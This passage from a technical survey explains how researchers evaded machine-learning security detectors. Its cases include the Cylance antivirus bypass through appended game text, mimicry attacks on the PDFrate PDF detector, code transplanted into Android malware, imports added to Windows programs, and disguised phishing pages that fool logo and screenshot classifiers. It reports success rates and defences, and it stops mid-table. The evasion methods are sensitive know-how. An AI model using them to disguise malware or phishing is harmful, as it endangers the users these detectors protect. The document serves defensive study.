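Override lists are an obvious target, because a file that matches a "harmless" entry passes regardless of the main model's score. A list of exact file hashes is hard to exploit, since any change to a file changes its hash. A region has to allow for differences between versions of a program, so an attacker could in principle alter a malicious file until it fell inside. Skylight Cyber considered this but gave up because the distance depended on thousands of features, some of them extremely hard to change. Luan and colleagues also describe regions that compare only the features a group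 of files has in common. These might be easier to enter, depending on how many features they use and how easily an attacker can change them.

The researchers also noticed that one of the list's few dozen entries had the name of a well-known online game. They guessed that the game had caused false positives and that Cylance had later retrained the main model to accept it. If so, the main model might favour anything that resembled the game.

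### Why text from a game counted as evidence

Programs contain a lot of readable text, such as error messages, menu labels and the names of functions. Cylance's engine looked up every piece of a file's text in a large table, and each match changed some of the features, whether or not the program ever used the text.

This made the text features much easier to manipulate than the others. An attacker can add unused text to almost any program without affecting what it does, whereas reducing the number of sections in a working program, for instance, takes work specific to that program. Turning a change in feature space into a working file is usually difficult, but here it took little effort as long as the attacker only needed to add text and not remove it.

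The attack also required text that counted strongly in a file's favour. A network learns whatever features separate harmless from malicious files in its training data, even if they have nothing to do with causing harm. *Adversarial ML* (Slawinski and Fu, 2019), a presentation by two Cylance employees less than three months after the attack, illustrates this with an image classifier that recognises wolves largely by the snow around them. Slawinski and Fu call such clues "snow features" and give certain text, header information and file size as examples in malware detection. If text from a game appears only in harmless training files, a model makes fewer training errors by treating it as a sign of safety, but it can then misclassify a malicious file to which someone has added the same text.

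It is less clear why the game's text had such a large effect. The researchers' theory about retraining was a guess, and Cylance published nothing about its training data that would confirm it. Permeh told Vice that the company might have "overestimated the goodness" of some attributes of harmless files. In September 2019, Skylight Cyber said that text from many other games worked just as well. That suggests a general bias towards games, which a single entry on the override list would not explain.

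Raff and colleagues regard the attack as a rediscovery of the "good word" attack on spam filters, in which a spammer adds words typical of legitimate mail. Researchers had published work on that attack and possible defences since 2005.

### From −852 to +999

The researchers' main example was Mimikatz, a tool for stealing passwords from Windows computers. They had changed one byte, which is enough to defeat a signature that matches only the exact file. Skylight Cyber estimated that more than half of competing products would have missed the altered file, but CylancePROTECT scored it −852, correctly identifying it as malicious. After the researchers added the game's text, the score rose to +999.

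The researchers had added about 5 MB of text, but only about 60 KB of it matched entries in the model's table, and adding just the matching text also changed the verdict.

The change was even larger than the scores suggest, because the last activation function squeezes large values towards −1 or +1. If that function was the hyperbolic tangent, which has the right range and is one of two the researchers mention, the sum going into it rose from about −1.27 to +4.92. In that case, the text raised the sum by almost five times the amount needed to bring the score to zero, enough to outweigh far stronger signs of malice than the network had detected in Mimikatz.

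Vice reports slightly different scores for Mimikatz, −799 and +998, perhaps because they came from another version of the tool. WannaCry, the ransomware that disrupted British hospitals in 2017, rose from −1,000 to +545.

### How often the attack worked

The researchers then tested ten prominent kinds of malware from a May 2019 list by the Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit, and 384 malicious files from online collections. Press reports gave different success rates for the larger test, including one in SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass*. The CERT Coordination Center, a Carnegie Mellon University group that publishes information on software vulnerabilities, gave another in its advisory *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), along with a figure from Cylance's own tests.

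| Source of the figure | Files | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Skylight Cyber | Ten prominent malware samples | 100% |
| Skylight Cyber | 384 malicious files, with the text added more than once | 88.54% |
| Vice | The same 384 files | About 84% |
| SecurityWeek | The same 384 files | Over 83% |
| CERT Coordination Center, on Skylight's tests | Not specified | About 85% |
| Cylance's internal tests, as reported by CERT Coordination Center | Not specified | 50% |

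The figures between 83% and 89% probably come from two rounds of tests on the same files. Adding the text once seems to have worked on about 84% of them. A result of 322 files (83.9%) would fit both press reports, and the advisory may have rounded it to 85%. Adding the text repeatedly raised the total to 340, which is the source of the "nearly 90%" in some accounts.

Few of these files could have passed before the researchers altered them. Their average score was then −0.92, according to Vice. No file can score below −1, so at most 8% could have scored above zero.

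Cylance's figure of 50% is harder to explain. Chance is unlikely to account for the difference, because a test of 384 files has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The advisory does not specify the files, the version of the product or what counted as success. Cylance may have used different malware, required each file to get past the whole product, or used a stricter threshold. BlackBerry's *Cylance Engine Integration Guide* (2024) suggests treating scores below −0.6 as malware, scores from −0.6 to 0 as suspicious and higher scores as safe. Under that scheme, a file whose score rose from −0.9 to −0.3 would count as suspicious rather than safe. The CERT Coordination Center considered the difference unimportant in practice, because an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

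### The dispute over a "universal bypass"

In its first statement, on the day of publication, Cylance acknowledged that an attacker could "bypass the anti-malware component of the product", according to SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution*. Three days later, BlackBerry (2019) denied that the technique was a universal bypass. It said that the technique affected one of several anti-malware components "in certain circumstances", which it did not specify. It also cited the product's other protections for memory, scripts and connected devices.

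Skylight Cyber had anticipated part of this reply. Its researchers ran altered files on virtual machines with CylancePROTECT active to see whether the product would block them for their behaviour, and it did not. This is stronger evidence than a changed score, and it shows that the other components could fail to stop an altered file. It does not show how often they would fail, because the researchers did not report how many files they ran or which protections were switched on.

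The two accounts are compatible because the weakness was in one component, but misleading that component could be enough to evade detection if its verdict took precedence. Ashkenazy partly blamed the failure on the lack of a second check on the AI's conclusion. "Universal" fits the method, since the same text worked on many kinds of malware without adjustment, but it overstates the results, since the product detected 44 of the 384 files even after repeated additions.

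The researchers also drew criticism for publishing before they told Cylance. Loeb (2019) called this "completely irresponsible" in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*. Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that the researchers did not regard the problem as a software vulnerability. They did withhold the text and the name of the game until September.

### The fix and its limits

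BlackBerry announced a three-part fix on 21 July. It added controls to the parser to detect manipulated features and stop them from affecting the score. It changed the model to detect when certain features had a disproportionate influence. It also removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. The company had already updated the model on its servers and planned to update the one on customers' computers within days.

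The parser controls work only if they detect the manipulation. Ashkenazy had told SearchSecurity that a quick fix based on a blacklist would be easy to defeat. Removing features is more reliable, because an attacker gains nothing by changing something the model does not use, but it also discards information that helped classify ordinary files. Ashkenazy thought a proper repair would require choosing new features that relied much less on text, then retraining the model and testing it thoroughly. Permeh expected retraining to be fairly quick. BlackBerry did not publish test results for the fix.

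In its September update, Skylight Cyber said the attack still worked on the home edition. Cylance had told the researchers that the business edition was fixed, but they could not verify this. The update also published the text, so anyone could then copy the attack and use it against home users. Raff and colleagues classify the case as one that researchers disclosed and that attackers might never have used.

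CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to block the published attack and make similar ones harder to find. It still advised customers to use other layers of protection, because the remaining features "almost certainly" gave attackers enough freedom to evade the model. It reasoned that Cylance's model was a neural network, and researchers had already fooled similar networks for recognising faces and driving cars. The rules that network traffic has to follow did not seem to prevent such attacks either. It acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files would restrict an attacker more. The later attack on Magika, which kept files of several formats valid, supports its expectation that attackers would still have enough freedom.

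In March 2020, the CERT Coordination Center followed with a more general advisory covering all neural networks trained by the usual method. The centre said it knew of no specific practical solution, but recommended adversarial training. Slawinski and Fu list adversarial training among CylancePROTECT's defences, along with less reliance on snow features and a check for files unlike anything in the training data, but they give no results.

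According to the 2024 BlackBerry guide, the override regions still adjusted verdicts between updates, and a file inside a "harmless" region always received a score of +1.0. Judging by the dates in their names, the model it listed for Windows programs was from August 2023, but those for Linux programs and older Office documents were from July 2018, a year before the attack. The researchers tested only Windows programs, so the older models may not have had the same weakness.

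### Other tests of antivirus products

No published test appears to have repeated the attack on the business edition after the fix. The German testing laboratory AV-TEST gave CylancePROTECT 4.5 out of 6 for protection in June 2020 and 3 in both August and October. Those scores measure ordinary detection, not resistance to evasion. AV-TEST lists no scores for the product between December 2015 and April 2020, so its results can't show whether removing features in 2019 made detection worse.

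*Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018) helps to explain why vendors found machine learning attractive. It compared four antivirus products with two machine-learning models by making small changes to malicious files. The antivirus products missed many more files after the changes, while the models' confidence changed by less than 1% on average. CylancePROTECT similarly detected the altered copy of Mimikatz. But Skylight's attack succeeded because the researchers knew which features the model favoured and chose their changes accordingly.

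More recent tests of commercial products have had mixed results. In May 2026, for *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček altered malware with several automated tools and submitted samples to VirusTotal, which then ran 70 antivirus engines. Most of the ten leading products they selected resisted fairly well, but some other engines were highly vulnerable. One of the more effective tools adds material from harmless programs, much as Skylight did. The study does not name the vendors, and their engines may run with different settings on VirusTotal. Košťál and Jureček also did not check whether the altered files still worked.

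*PhantomCall* (September 2026) tested 5,029 altered programs on three commercial antivirus engines installed that April. The attack adds material that changes the apparent pattern of calls between a program's functions but leaves the original code and data in place. Between 14% and 18% of the altered programs evaded each engine. These rates are not directly comparable with Skylight's 84% to 89%, because the programs had been altered to mislead two research models rather than the commercial engines. An attacker who could study one of those engines as closely as Skylight studied Cylance's might do better.

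## PDF, Android and Windows malware detectors: evasion when the file must still work

Most features are harder to change than the unused text that misled Cylance's model, because they depend on each other or on what the file does. An attack algorithm that works only with numbers can therefore produce values that no real file could have. In an extreme example from *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov's algorithm tried to make a malicious PDF look harmless by giving it a size of −426,760 bytes and a format version of −4. The file they built was 26,782 bytes long and kept its original version number.

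### PDFrate: what the attacker knew

The target was PDFrate, a research website that scored uploaded PDFs for signs of malware. It used a random forest of 1,000 decision trees that each voted on a file, and the file's score was the percentage that voted "malicious". The trees used 202 features, such as the file's size, its number of fonts and the length of the author's name. To save time, PDFrate searched the raw bytes for text patterns instead of interpreting the file as a PDF reader would.

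That shortcut made the attack possible, because a PDF reader uses an index to find the parts of the file it needs and ignores the rest. Šrndić and Laskov inserted dummy content that PDF readers would skip but PDFrate would count. The malicious content stayed intact, and a separate analysis service, Wepawet, confirmed that the altered files were still malicious. The later attack on Magika also changed only bytes that did not affect how a file worked.

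With this method, the researchers could set 35 features freely and increase another 33, which together made up about a third of the total. These features depended on one another. For the file with the impossible size, the algorithm's target was an author field of length zero that also contained two lower-case letters, one capital, three digits and five other characters. The field in the finished file had 11 characters. The researchers translated each feature separately and hoped that the result would be close enough to the target.

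They tested four attackers. All of them knew the 135 features that PDFrate's developers had documented. Some also had the training data or knew the type of model and its settings. Those without the training data used a substitute collection of 10,000 PDFs from VirusTotal and web searches. Those who did not know the model type trained a support vector machine (SVM), which separates two categories with the widest possible margin.

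The simpler of the two attacks, mimicry, copies the feature values of a harmless file. The researchers tried 30 harmless files for each malicious one and kept the version that scored best on the attacker's own model. The other attack follows the gradient of the substitute SVM and also steers towards values common among harmless files. It does not work directly on a random forest, which has no gradient, so the researchers used it only when the attacker's model was an SVM.

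Both attacks started from 100 malicious files that PDFrate had been trained on, which should have made them the hardest to disguise. Before the changes, 97 of them scored 100%.

| Attacker's knowledge beyond the features | Best attack tested | Median score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gradient | About 33% |
| Model type and settings | Mimicry | 37% |
| Training data | Gradient | 29% |
| Both | Mimicry | 28% |

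The attacker who knew the model type seems worse off only because the gradient attack was unavailable to that attacker. With mimicry alone, the median was about 42% for an attacker who knew only the features and 37% for one who also knew the model type.

An attacker who knew the features and had a reasonable collection of PDFs did almost as well as one who could build a close copy of PDFrate. But the original training data helped the attacker predict PDFrate's scores more reliably. When the attacker trained a random forest on the substitute collection, the disguised files had a median score of about 18% on that model and 37% on PDFrate. With the original training data, the medians were 29% on the attacker's model and 28% on PDFrate.

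PDFrate's developers had not published a detection threshold, so the number of successful evasions depends on where an operator sets it. At a threshold of 50%, at least three-quarters of the altered files would have passed as benign in every test except mimicry by the attacker with the least knowledge.

PDFrate was a working public service, but the study tested only its model, without a sandbox or second scanner. Šrndić and Laskov admit that their insertions would be trivial to detect for anyone who knew what to look for. They thought an attacker could hide the changes by rewriting the file, though this would be more likely to break it.

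### A defence trained on the wrong attack

PDFrate's developers expected attackers to evade detection by giving the six most informative features random values typical of harmless files. To defend against this, they altered some of the malicious training examples in the same way, an early form of adversarial training.

Šrndić and Laskov repeated the experiment with the ten most informative features and confirmed that the defence worked against that attack. It gave almost no protection against their own mimicry attack, which reduced accuracy to below 10%. The model resisted mimicry when they added mimicry examples to the training data instead, so the defender had to anticipate the right attack.

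The developers' guess was also poor, because they had simulated the attack only in feature space. When Šrndić and Laskov tried to build real PDFs with the same feature values, they could change only five of the ten features directly, and each change disturbed others. The attack had badly damaged the model in simulation but was ineffective with real files. PDFrate's defence therefore prepared the model for feature values that an attacker would struggle to produce, while leaving out others that could be produced fairly easily.

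### Conditions for a working attack

Pierazzi and colleagues turned these difficulties into a formal description that applies to any kind of object. An attacker applies a sequence of transformations **T** to an object *z* and gets a new object **T**(*z*). The sequence is valid only if it meets four constraints:

- *Available transformations* (𝒯). The attacker can use only changes that are possible in practice, such as adding code to a program.
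- *Preserved behaviour* (Υ). The new object must pass a set of tests showing that it still does what the attacker needs.
- *Plausibility* (Π). The new object must look realistic to a person who inspects it.
- *Survival of preprocessing* (Λ). The changes must remain after any cleaning the defender is likely to do. For each cleaning step *A*, this means *A*(**T**(*z*)) = **T**(*z*).

Γ denotes the set of all four constraints. The PDFrate attack satisfies some better than others. Its files still worked, but a scanner that first rebuilt each PDF from the parts that PDF reading software uses would have removed the dummy content.

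Meeting the constraints usually changes features that the attacker had no wish to change. If the attacker adds a call to some function, for example, the program may also need valid inputs for the call and a library that contains the function. Pierazzi and colleagues call the resulting changes side-effect features and write them as η. If δ\* is the change the attacker wanted, the features of the real object are

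φ(**T**(*z*)) = *x* + δ\* + η.

The side effects may raise or lower the score, and the attacker usually cannot calculate them in advance. The attacker can aim well past the threshold so that an unfavourable η does not bring the file back over it.

Before building anything, the attacker can check whether the attack is possible in feature space. Let Ω be the limits that the real-world constraints place on the features. As before, a file counts as benign when *f* is below zero. A working attack can exist only if

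there is a δ within Ω such that *f*(*x* + δ) < 0.

To prove this, suppose a valid altered file gets past the classifier. The difference between its features and the original's is then a permitted δ that makes *f* negative. So if no such δ exists, no such file exists.

This necessary condition does not guarantee that the attacker can build the file. An attack is certain to exist if a second condition also holds:

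for every δ within Ω, there is a valid **T** such that φ(**T**(*z*)) = *x* + δ.

This condition means that the attacker can produce any permitted combination of features exactly, with no side effects, and so could apply δ\* one feature at a time. Digital images come close to this, because an attacker can edit each pixel separately. Software rarely does, but the condition is much stronger than an attack requires, since a single working file is enough.

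The necessary condition rules out an attack only if Ω covers everything the attacker could do. If a researcher allows changes to 20 features and finds no way past the detector, an attacker who can change 60 may still succeed. Robustness certificates for malware classifiers have a similar limit, because they cover only the changes that the proof allows for.

### An invented example

Suppose an Android detector gives each feature a weight and labels an app malicious if the weights of its features add up to more than zero. A malicious app has a total of 1.0. Harmless apps often contain a calendar screen, so that feature has a weight of −1.5. The attack is easy in feature space, because adding the calendar feature brings the total to −0.5.

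A working calendar screen needs other things, however. The code loads a library with a weight of 0.2 and asks for permission to read the user's contacts, which has a weight of 0.6. The real app therefore scores

*f* = 1.0 − 1.5 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.3,

and the detector still blocks it. Here δ\* is the calendar feature, and η consists of the library and the permission.

Suppose another malicious app also starts at 1.0 but already requests the contacts permission. The detector records only whether a feature is present, so requesting the permission again adds nothing to the score. The same calendar code brings this app to 1.0 − 1.5 + 0.2 = −0.3, and it passes. Identical code can have different side effects in different programs, so an attacker has to measure the result for each one.

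### Transplanting code into Android malware

Pierazzi and colleagues tested their ideas on Drebin, a research detector that works much like the invented one. Drebin is an SVM that checks whether an app contains particular permissions, web addresses, screens and other components. They also attacked Sec-SVM, a hardened version that limits the weight of any one feature, so an attacker has to change more features to evade it.

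The attack transplants pieces of code from harmless apps into malware. It copies each piece together with the other code that piece depends on, to reduce the risk of broken code. It first tests the piece in a nearly empty app to measure its side effects, and discards it if it makes an app look more malicious overall. For each malicious app, the attack then adds the pieces that most lower the detector's maliciousness score until the detector should accept the app.

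The added code runs only if a certain condition is true, and the condition is always false, so the malware behaves as before. The researchers made the condition hard for analysis software to recognise as false, because the software could otherwise delete the dead code. They also rejected any piece of code that added more than one permission, or any permission that Android classes as dangerous, because a long list of permissions might arouse suspicion.

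The 2020 version of the study used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, roughly a tenth of them malicious. The attacker had white-box access, and every altered app that the program managed to generate evaded its target. A later version used about 150,000 apps from 2016 and 2018 and again found that evading both detectors was feasible.

That rate excludes apps on which the transplanting software failed. The software ran without errors on 89.5% of apps in the easiest test against Drebin and on 73.3% in the hardest test against Sec-SVM, where the attacker aimed well past the threshold. The researchers attribute the failures to bugs in a research tool, which a determined attacker might fix. Until those bugs are fixed, the practical success rate is closer to 73–90%.

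Sec-SVM also missed more malware before any attack. Of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, Drebin detected 5,330 (90%) and Sec-SVM detected 4,108 (69%). Some of that gap came from differences in how the researchers trained the two models. If every software failure counts as a failed attack, about 91% of all the test malware could get past Drebin in the easier test and about 86% could get past Sec-SVM, including the apps that each model missed without an attack. On these figures, the hardening greatly reduced ordinary detection and only slightly improved detection under attack.

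Evading Sec-SVM did require changing more features, on average more than 50 out of 10,000. But one transplanted piece of code can change many features at once, so the number of changed features is a poor measure of the attacker's effort. General statistics for the altered apps differed little between the two targets, and most apps stayed within the normal range for harmless ones. Altering an app usually took less than 100 seconds and never more than about 33 minutes.

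The researchers installed and started the altered apps on an emulator, a simulated phone. This showed that the apps were not obviously broken, but it did not test every malicious function. Both targets were single models that examine an app's code without running it. A full security product might also monitor what the app does, which the transplanted code would not hide.

A detector could resist this kind of attack if adding features could only raise its score. Pierazzi and colleagues discuss an earlier Windows malware detector of this type. It had many false positives and lost an average of 13% in detection. An attacker might also reverse the attack by transplanting a small amount of malicious code into a harmless app.

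### Retraining Android detectors

Adversarial training is another possible response, and the experience with PDFrate suggests that the choice of training examples matters greatly. Feature-space attacks alter only the list of numbers that represents an app. Generating them takes much less work than building thousands of working apps, so defenders have a reason to train on them. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) tested whether this training would protect Drebin from three attacks that produce real apps. Before retraining, Drebin withstood between 42% and 80% of the altered apps, depending on the attack. Retraining on feature-space attacks did not prepare it for any of the three, and its resistance to one of them fell by 2%.

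This fits the idea of side effects, because real altered apps contain features that the attacker did not choose, and a feature-space simulation leaves those out. A model trained on such simulations may learn to resist feature combinations that never occur in practice. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues (2024) still thought that too little research had examined how well adversarial training finds and strengthens a malware classifier's weak areas without harming its performance on unaltered files.

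### Windows programs with extra imports

Attacks on Windows detectors also tend to add material, because removing anything may break the program. GAMMA, a black-box method that Demetrio and colleagues published in 2021, injects content from harmless programs into unused parts of a malicious file. It balances the chance of evasion against the amount of added content, since otherwise the file could grow suspiciously large.

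A more recent attack adds imports, which are entries in a program's list of the Windows functions it might call. A program that imports functions for encrypting files and sending data looks different from a text editor, so imports are useful evidence for a detector. But a program can list a function and never call it. Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Look Benign*, tried to make malware resemble a particular kind of harmless software, such as office or multimedia programs.

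They collected 3,799 Windows files, 678 of them malicious, and recorded which of 2,713 functions each one imported. Their detector combined the votes of four models and caught 87.5% of the malware. For each malicious file, the attack first finds the category of harmless software that it already resembles most. A neural network then gives every missing import *j* a score *s*ⱼ between 0 and 1 for how much it would help the disguise. If *x*ⱼ is 1 when the file has the import and 0 when it does not, the network's output is

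*x̃*ⱼ = *x*ⱼ + (1 − *x*ⱼ)*s*ⱼ.

When the file already contains an import, the second term is zero, so the attack can never remove that import. The attacker then adds the highest-scoring imports, up to a fixed number.

Dautartas and colleagues compared this with two simpler methods: adding the most common imports in the chosen category and adding imports at random. The percentages are the share of malware the detector still caught, averaged over 20 runs.

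| Imports added | Chosen by the network | Most common in the category | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 84% | 87% |
| 10 | 59% | 77% | 87% |
| 20 | 30% | 69% | 87% |
| 50 | 5% | 50% | 85% |

Adding random imports had almost no effect, so the choice of imports mattered far more than their number. At 20 imports, the network's results had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points between runs, and 99% of the files that evaded detection were classified in the intended category. The researchers suggest that a system might trust malware more if the malware resembled a security tool, for example, but they did not test this.

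The attacker in this experiment was well informed. The attack did not use the detector's parameters, but it did use the detector's training set of about 2,660 files, and the researchers trained a substitute on the probabilities the detector gave for every file. An outsider would need a similar number of probabilities from the detector, or would have to build a less accurate substitute. The target was also a single model that used only imports, and its detection rate would be low for a commercial product even before the attack.

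To test the method on other detectors, the researchers added 50 imports to each of ten real malicious files and submitted the files to VirusTotal. The average number of engines that flagged a file fell from 48.7 to 22.3, out of about 71. At least 12 engines flagged each file.

This test does not isolate the effect of the chosen imports, because adding them required other changes to the files. An extra import changes only a single 0 to a 1 in feature space, but in the real files the researchers had to rebuild the import list, append two new sections and redirect the original calls through added code. Any of those side effects could have changed an engine's verdict, and any alteration at all would have defeated a signature for the exact original file. A control with random imports and the same new structure would have shown whether the choice of imports mattered, but the study reports none.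 Pierazzi and colleagues had criticised an older attack for redirecting imports in this way, because malware authors already use the technique and a scanner could treat it as suspicious. Many engines evidently did not treat it as suspicious, or did not give it enough weight.

Dautartas and colleagues argue that their way of building the ten files keeps them working, but they report no test of the malicious functions. VirusTotal's engines are also not the complete products that customers install, so behaviour monitoring might still have stopped the files. The *PhantomCall* test was closer to a customer's situation because it used installed commercial engines.

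## Phishing-page detectors: what attackers do in practice

A phishing page imitates the website of a bank, shop or mail service, usually to steal a visitor's password. Just as altered malware must still run, an altered phishing page must still convince people. Visual detectors take advantage of this by looking for pages that resemble a well-known brand's website but have a web address that doesn't belong to the brand.

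### From web address to warning

*I can't recognize (yet)* (Yuan, Rado and colleagues, 2026) describes how phishing-page detectors usually work. The detector opens a suspicious address in an automated browser and takes a screenshot. One model finds the logo, and another compares it with a reference list of logos from brands that phishers often imitate. If a logo matches, the detector checks whether the page's domain belongs to that brand. For example, it flags a page with PayPal's logo on an unrelated domain as phishing. Some detectors compare the whole screenshot instead of the logo.

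PhishIntention, a leading research detector, has a reference list covering 277 brands. It turns each logo into a list of numbers and compares a logo *a* from the page with a logo *b* from the reference list by their cosine similarity,

*S*(*a*, *b*) = Σ*a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (√Σ*a*ᵢ² × √Σ*b*ᵢ²),

which is 1 when the two lists are proportional. In the version that Yuan and colleagues describe, a match requires a similarity above 0.87. If a fake PayPal logo scores 0.84 against the real one and lower against every other logo, the detector finds no brand, so it has no domain to check.

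If the detector can't match a page to a brand on its list, it treats the page as harmless. The designers had little choice, because most web pages belong to no brand on the list. As a result, the detector fails open, meaning it lets a page through when a check gives no usable answer.

The domain check is the hardest step to fool, since an attacker can't normally put a page on PayPal's domain. It runs only if the screenshot shows what the visitor will see, the first model finds the logo, and the reference list contains a version of it similar enough to match. An attacker who disrupts any of these steps bypasses the check, much as a misrouted PDF bypasses Gmail's PDF scanner. Roh, Jeon and colleagues (2025) point out that most earlier studies tested the individual neural networks rather than the whole detector.

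### One hundred pages that confused a commercial detector

Apruzzese and colleagues wanted to know whether criminals use the attacks that researchers study. They first searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The word "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They next examined the logs of a phishing detector run by an unnamed security company.

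This detector combines several image classifiers into a confidence score. It blocks or allows most pages automatically and sends uncertain cases to human analysts. In July 2022, it processed hundreds of thousands of pages. The researchers considered only the 40 domains that phishers imitated most, for which the detector had marked 9,174 pages as uncertain.

Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 screenshots for pages that might be adversarial examples, stopping when they had 100. They discarded the others because those pages were simply unlike anything in the training data, such as pages with a new logo. They then tried to work out what had confused the detector on each of the 100 pages.

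| Apparent tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Multiple forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login wording | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined tactics. Several interfere with software that reads text in images, as phishers have done for decades. None of them requires knowledge of the detector's model.

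Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that attackers use low-effort methods that are "unlikely to result from gradient computations". They acknowledge that they cannot be certain, because the only sure way to learn how someone made a page is to ask them. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), which reused the pages in a user study, also warns that attackers may not have intended the tactics inferred from their pages, since a blurred logo, for example, could be a deliberate trick or just a bad copy.

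The sample is also limited because the researchers drew it entirely from pages the detector was uncertain about. A capable attacker would aim for a page that the detector confidently accepts, and such a page would never have reached the analysts' queue. The researchers also judged the pages by eye, and gradient-based changes can be too small to see. The sample is therefore good evidence that attackers use simple tactics and that these can make a commercial detector uncertain, but weak evidence that nobody uses more advanced ones.

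The 100 pages, about 2% of those reviewed, are also weak evidence of how common evasion is. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) refers to more than 9,000 "evasions" in one month, but that appears to be the number of uncertain pages, most of which probably involved no attempt at evasion.

### The 2021 evasion contest

The same paper analyses a contest in evading phishing detectors. Contestants received ten phishing pages and had to change each page's code so that seven detectors would give it a phishing probability below 0.1. According to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track*, the page still had to look the same in a browser. Each page that got past a detector earned one point, for a maximum of 70, and the number of queries broke ties.

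Four teams scored 70 points, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries, including the 70 needed to submit a complete solution. By query count, the winners, two scientists from Kaspersky, had the most efficient attack, but Apruzzese and colleagues judged efficiency differently after examining the submission times. The third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12. The winners finished on day 42, the last day of the contest, and relied on detailed knowledge of how web pages are built. The fourth team's thousands of queries were automated and probably took little human effort.

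The winners first considered training a substitute model, which takes many queries, but dropped the idea when they saw how few queries the leaders had used. Their second submission contained nine pages that evaded all seven detectors. They must have done much of the work in private, where it didn't add to their query count.

A cap of 1,000 queries would have stopped only the fourth team's attack, which probably needed the least labour. A cap still slows attackers down if it forces them to replace a script with weeks of expert work.

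The contest was easier than a real attack in one important respect, because every query returned an exact probability. An attacker facing the commercial detector described above would have to subscribe to the company's product, visit their own phishing page and wait to see whether it was blocklisted.

### The cheapest method that works

Apruzzese and colleagues explain these findings in terms of cost. Criminals attack when they expect the benefit to exceed the cost, so if blurring a logo is enough, they have no reason to train a substitute model. The researchers argue that defenders should weigh costs and benefits too, and give priority to likely attacks. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, 27% did not mention cost, and only 20% included experiments on real systems.

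They also report a Twitter exchange from July 2022 in which Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, asked why the company should prioritise adversarial examples when many more common attacks already got past detection. Berlin said the expensive part was building a tool that could produce varied attacks without leaving a recognisable pattern, not calculating the adversarial change. He expected Sophos to block most published attacks within hours if anyone used them at scale. Battista Biggio, a prominent researcher in the field, replied that the changes could look perfectly legitimate and that the research showed how insecure some models were.

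Apruzzese and colleagues thought both views had merit, because Berlin was considering mass attacks, while many researchers study small-scale attackers. A criminal who sends a million messages leaves plenty of examples from which a company can write a signature, but someone targeting a single executive leaves very few. AI coding agents have also made it much cheaper to build attack tools since 2022.

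The Gmail result doesn't contradict the claim about what criminals have done, since the attackers were Google's own researchers. But when a model's parameters are public, as Magika's were, computing gradients may well be the easiest method that works.

Nasr and colleagues respond to the argument that real attackers do not compute gradients. An attacker could make random changes to a file, test each version on the model and keep the best one. This would differ from their procedure mainly in how the attacker chose candidates, though it would presumably take more attempts. Criminals' lack of interest in gradients is therefore limited reassurance for defenders, because trial and error can exploit the same weakness.

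*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about systems that detect intruders on a network. It cites earlier work that found no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a system, and adds that outsiders have neither the model nor a way to query it. That reasoning is sound for a detector inside a company's network, but it doesn't apply to a model that the vendor installs on the attacker's own computer, as Cylance did and Google does with Chrome.

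### Chrome's image classifier

*A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (Miao, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes three checks for phishing in Chrome, which has about five billion users. The browser first looks up the address on a blacklist. A simple statistical model then scores the address, the page's code and its wording, and Chrome reports any page that scores above 0.5 to Google for further inspection. The third check, which was new at the time, is a neural network that examines a screenshot of the page.

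To save computing time, Chrome shrinks the screenshot to 48 by 48 pixels, then enlarges it again for the network. On a full-HD screen, each of those 2,304 pixels covers about 900 pixels of the original. The network returns one score for "benign" and 18 for different kinds of phishing, which probably correspond to frequently imitated brands. Each of the 18 has its own threshold.

Miao and colleagues extracted the network from a running copy of Chromium, the open-source version of the browser. Google had stored it in a compact format that did not support gradient calculations, so they converted it to one that did. The attack first found changes to the shrunken screenshot that would mislead the network, then worked out a full-size image that would shrink to the same result, and finally built a working page from that image. The second step moves the attack from feature space to problem space,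 which is necessary because an attacker controls the page but not the shrunken copy.

The researchers started with 135 real phishing pages that the network had detected. After the changes, it missed all of them, and the pages still looked much like the originals. The researchers also report that an evasion technique published in 2016 still worked against the statistical model. A new phishing page is not yet on the blacklist, so an attacker could in principle get past all three checks.

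The network had already caught all 135 pages, so the result shows how easily an attacker can undo a detection, but not how much phishing Chrome catches in ordinary use. Google may also have changed the model since 2023. Miao and colleagues found that two lightweight defences restored detection of most of the altered pages, although an attack designed around those defences would be a harder test.

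This attack takes far more skill than blurring a logo. But every copy of the browser contains the model, and once someone has written the attack software, they can reuse it on many pages.

### Seven detectors on 451,514 real pages

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested research detectors on phishing pages collected between July 2021 and July 2023. They gave the detectors comparable brand knowledge, then updated the reference lists with newer logos and screenshots. The table shows detection rates for six detectors with the updated lists. The last column comes from a separate test on 2,500 snapshots of 100 legitimate websites.

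| Detector | What it compares | Detected, listed brands only | Detected, all brands | Legitimate pages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhishIntention | Logo | 66% | 53% | 0% |
| Phishpedia | Logo | 88% | 70% | 16% |
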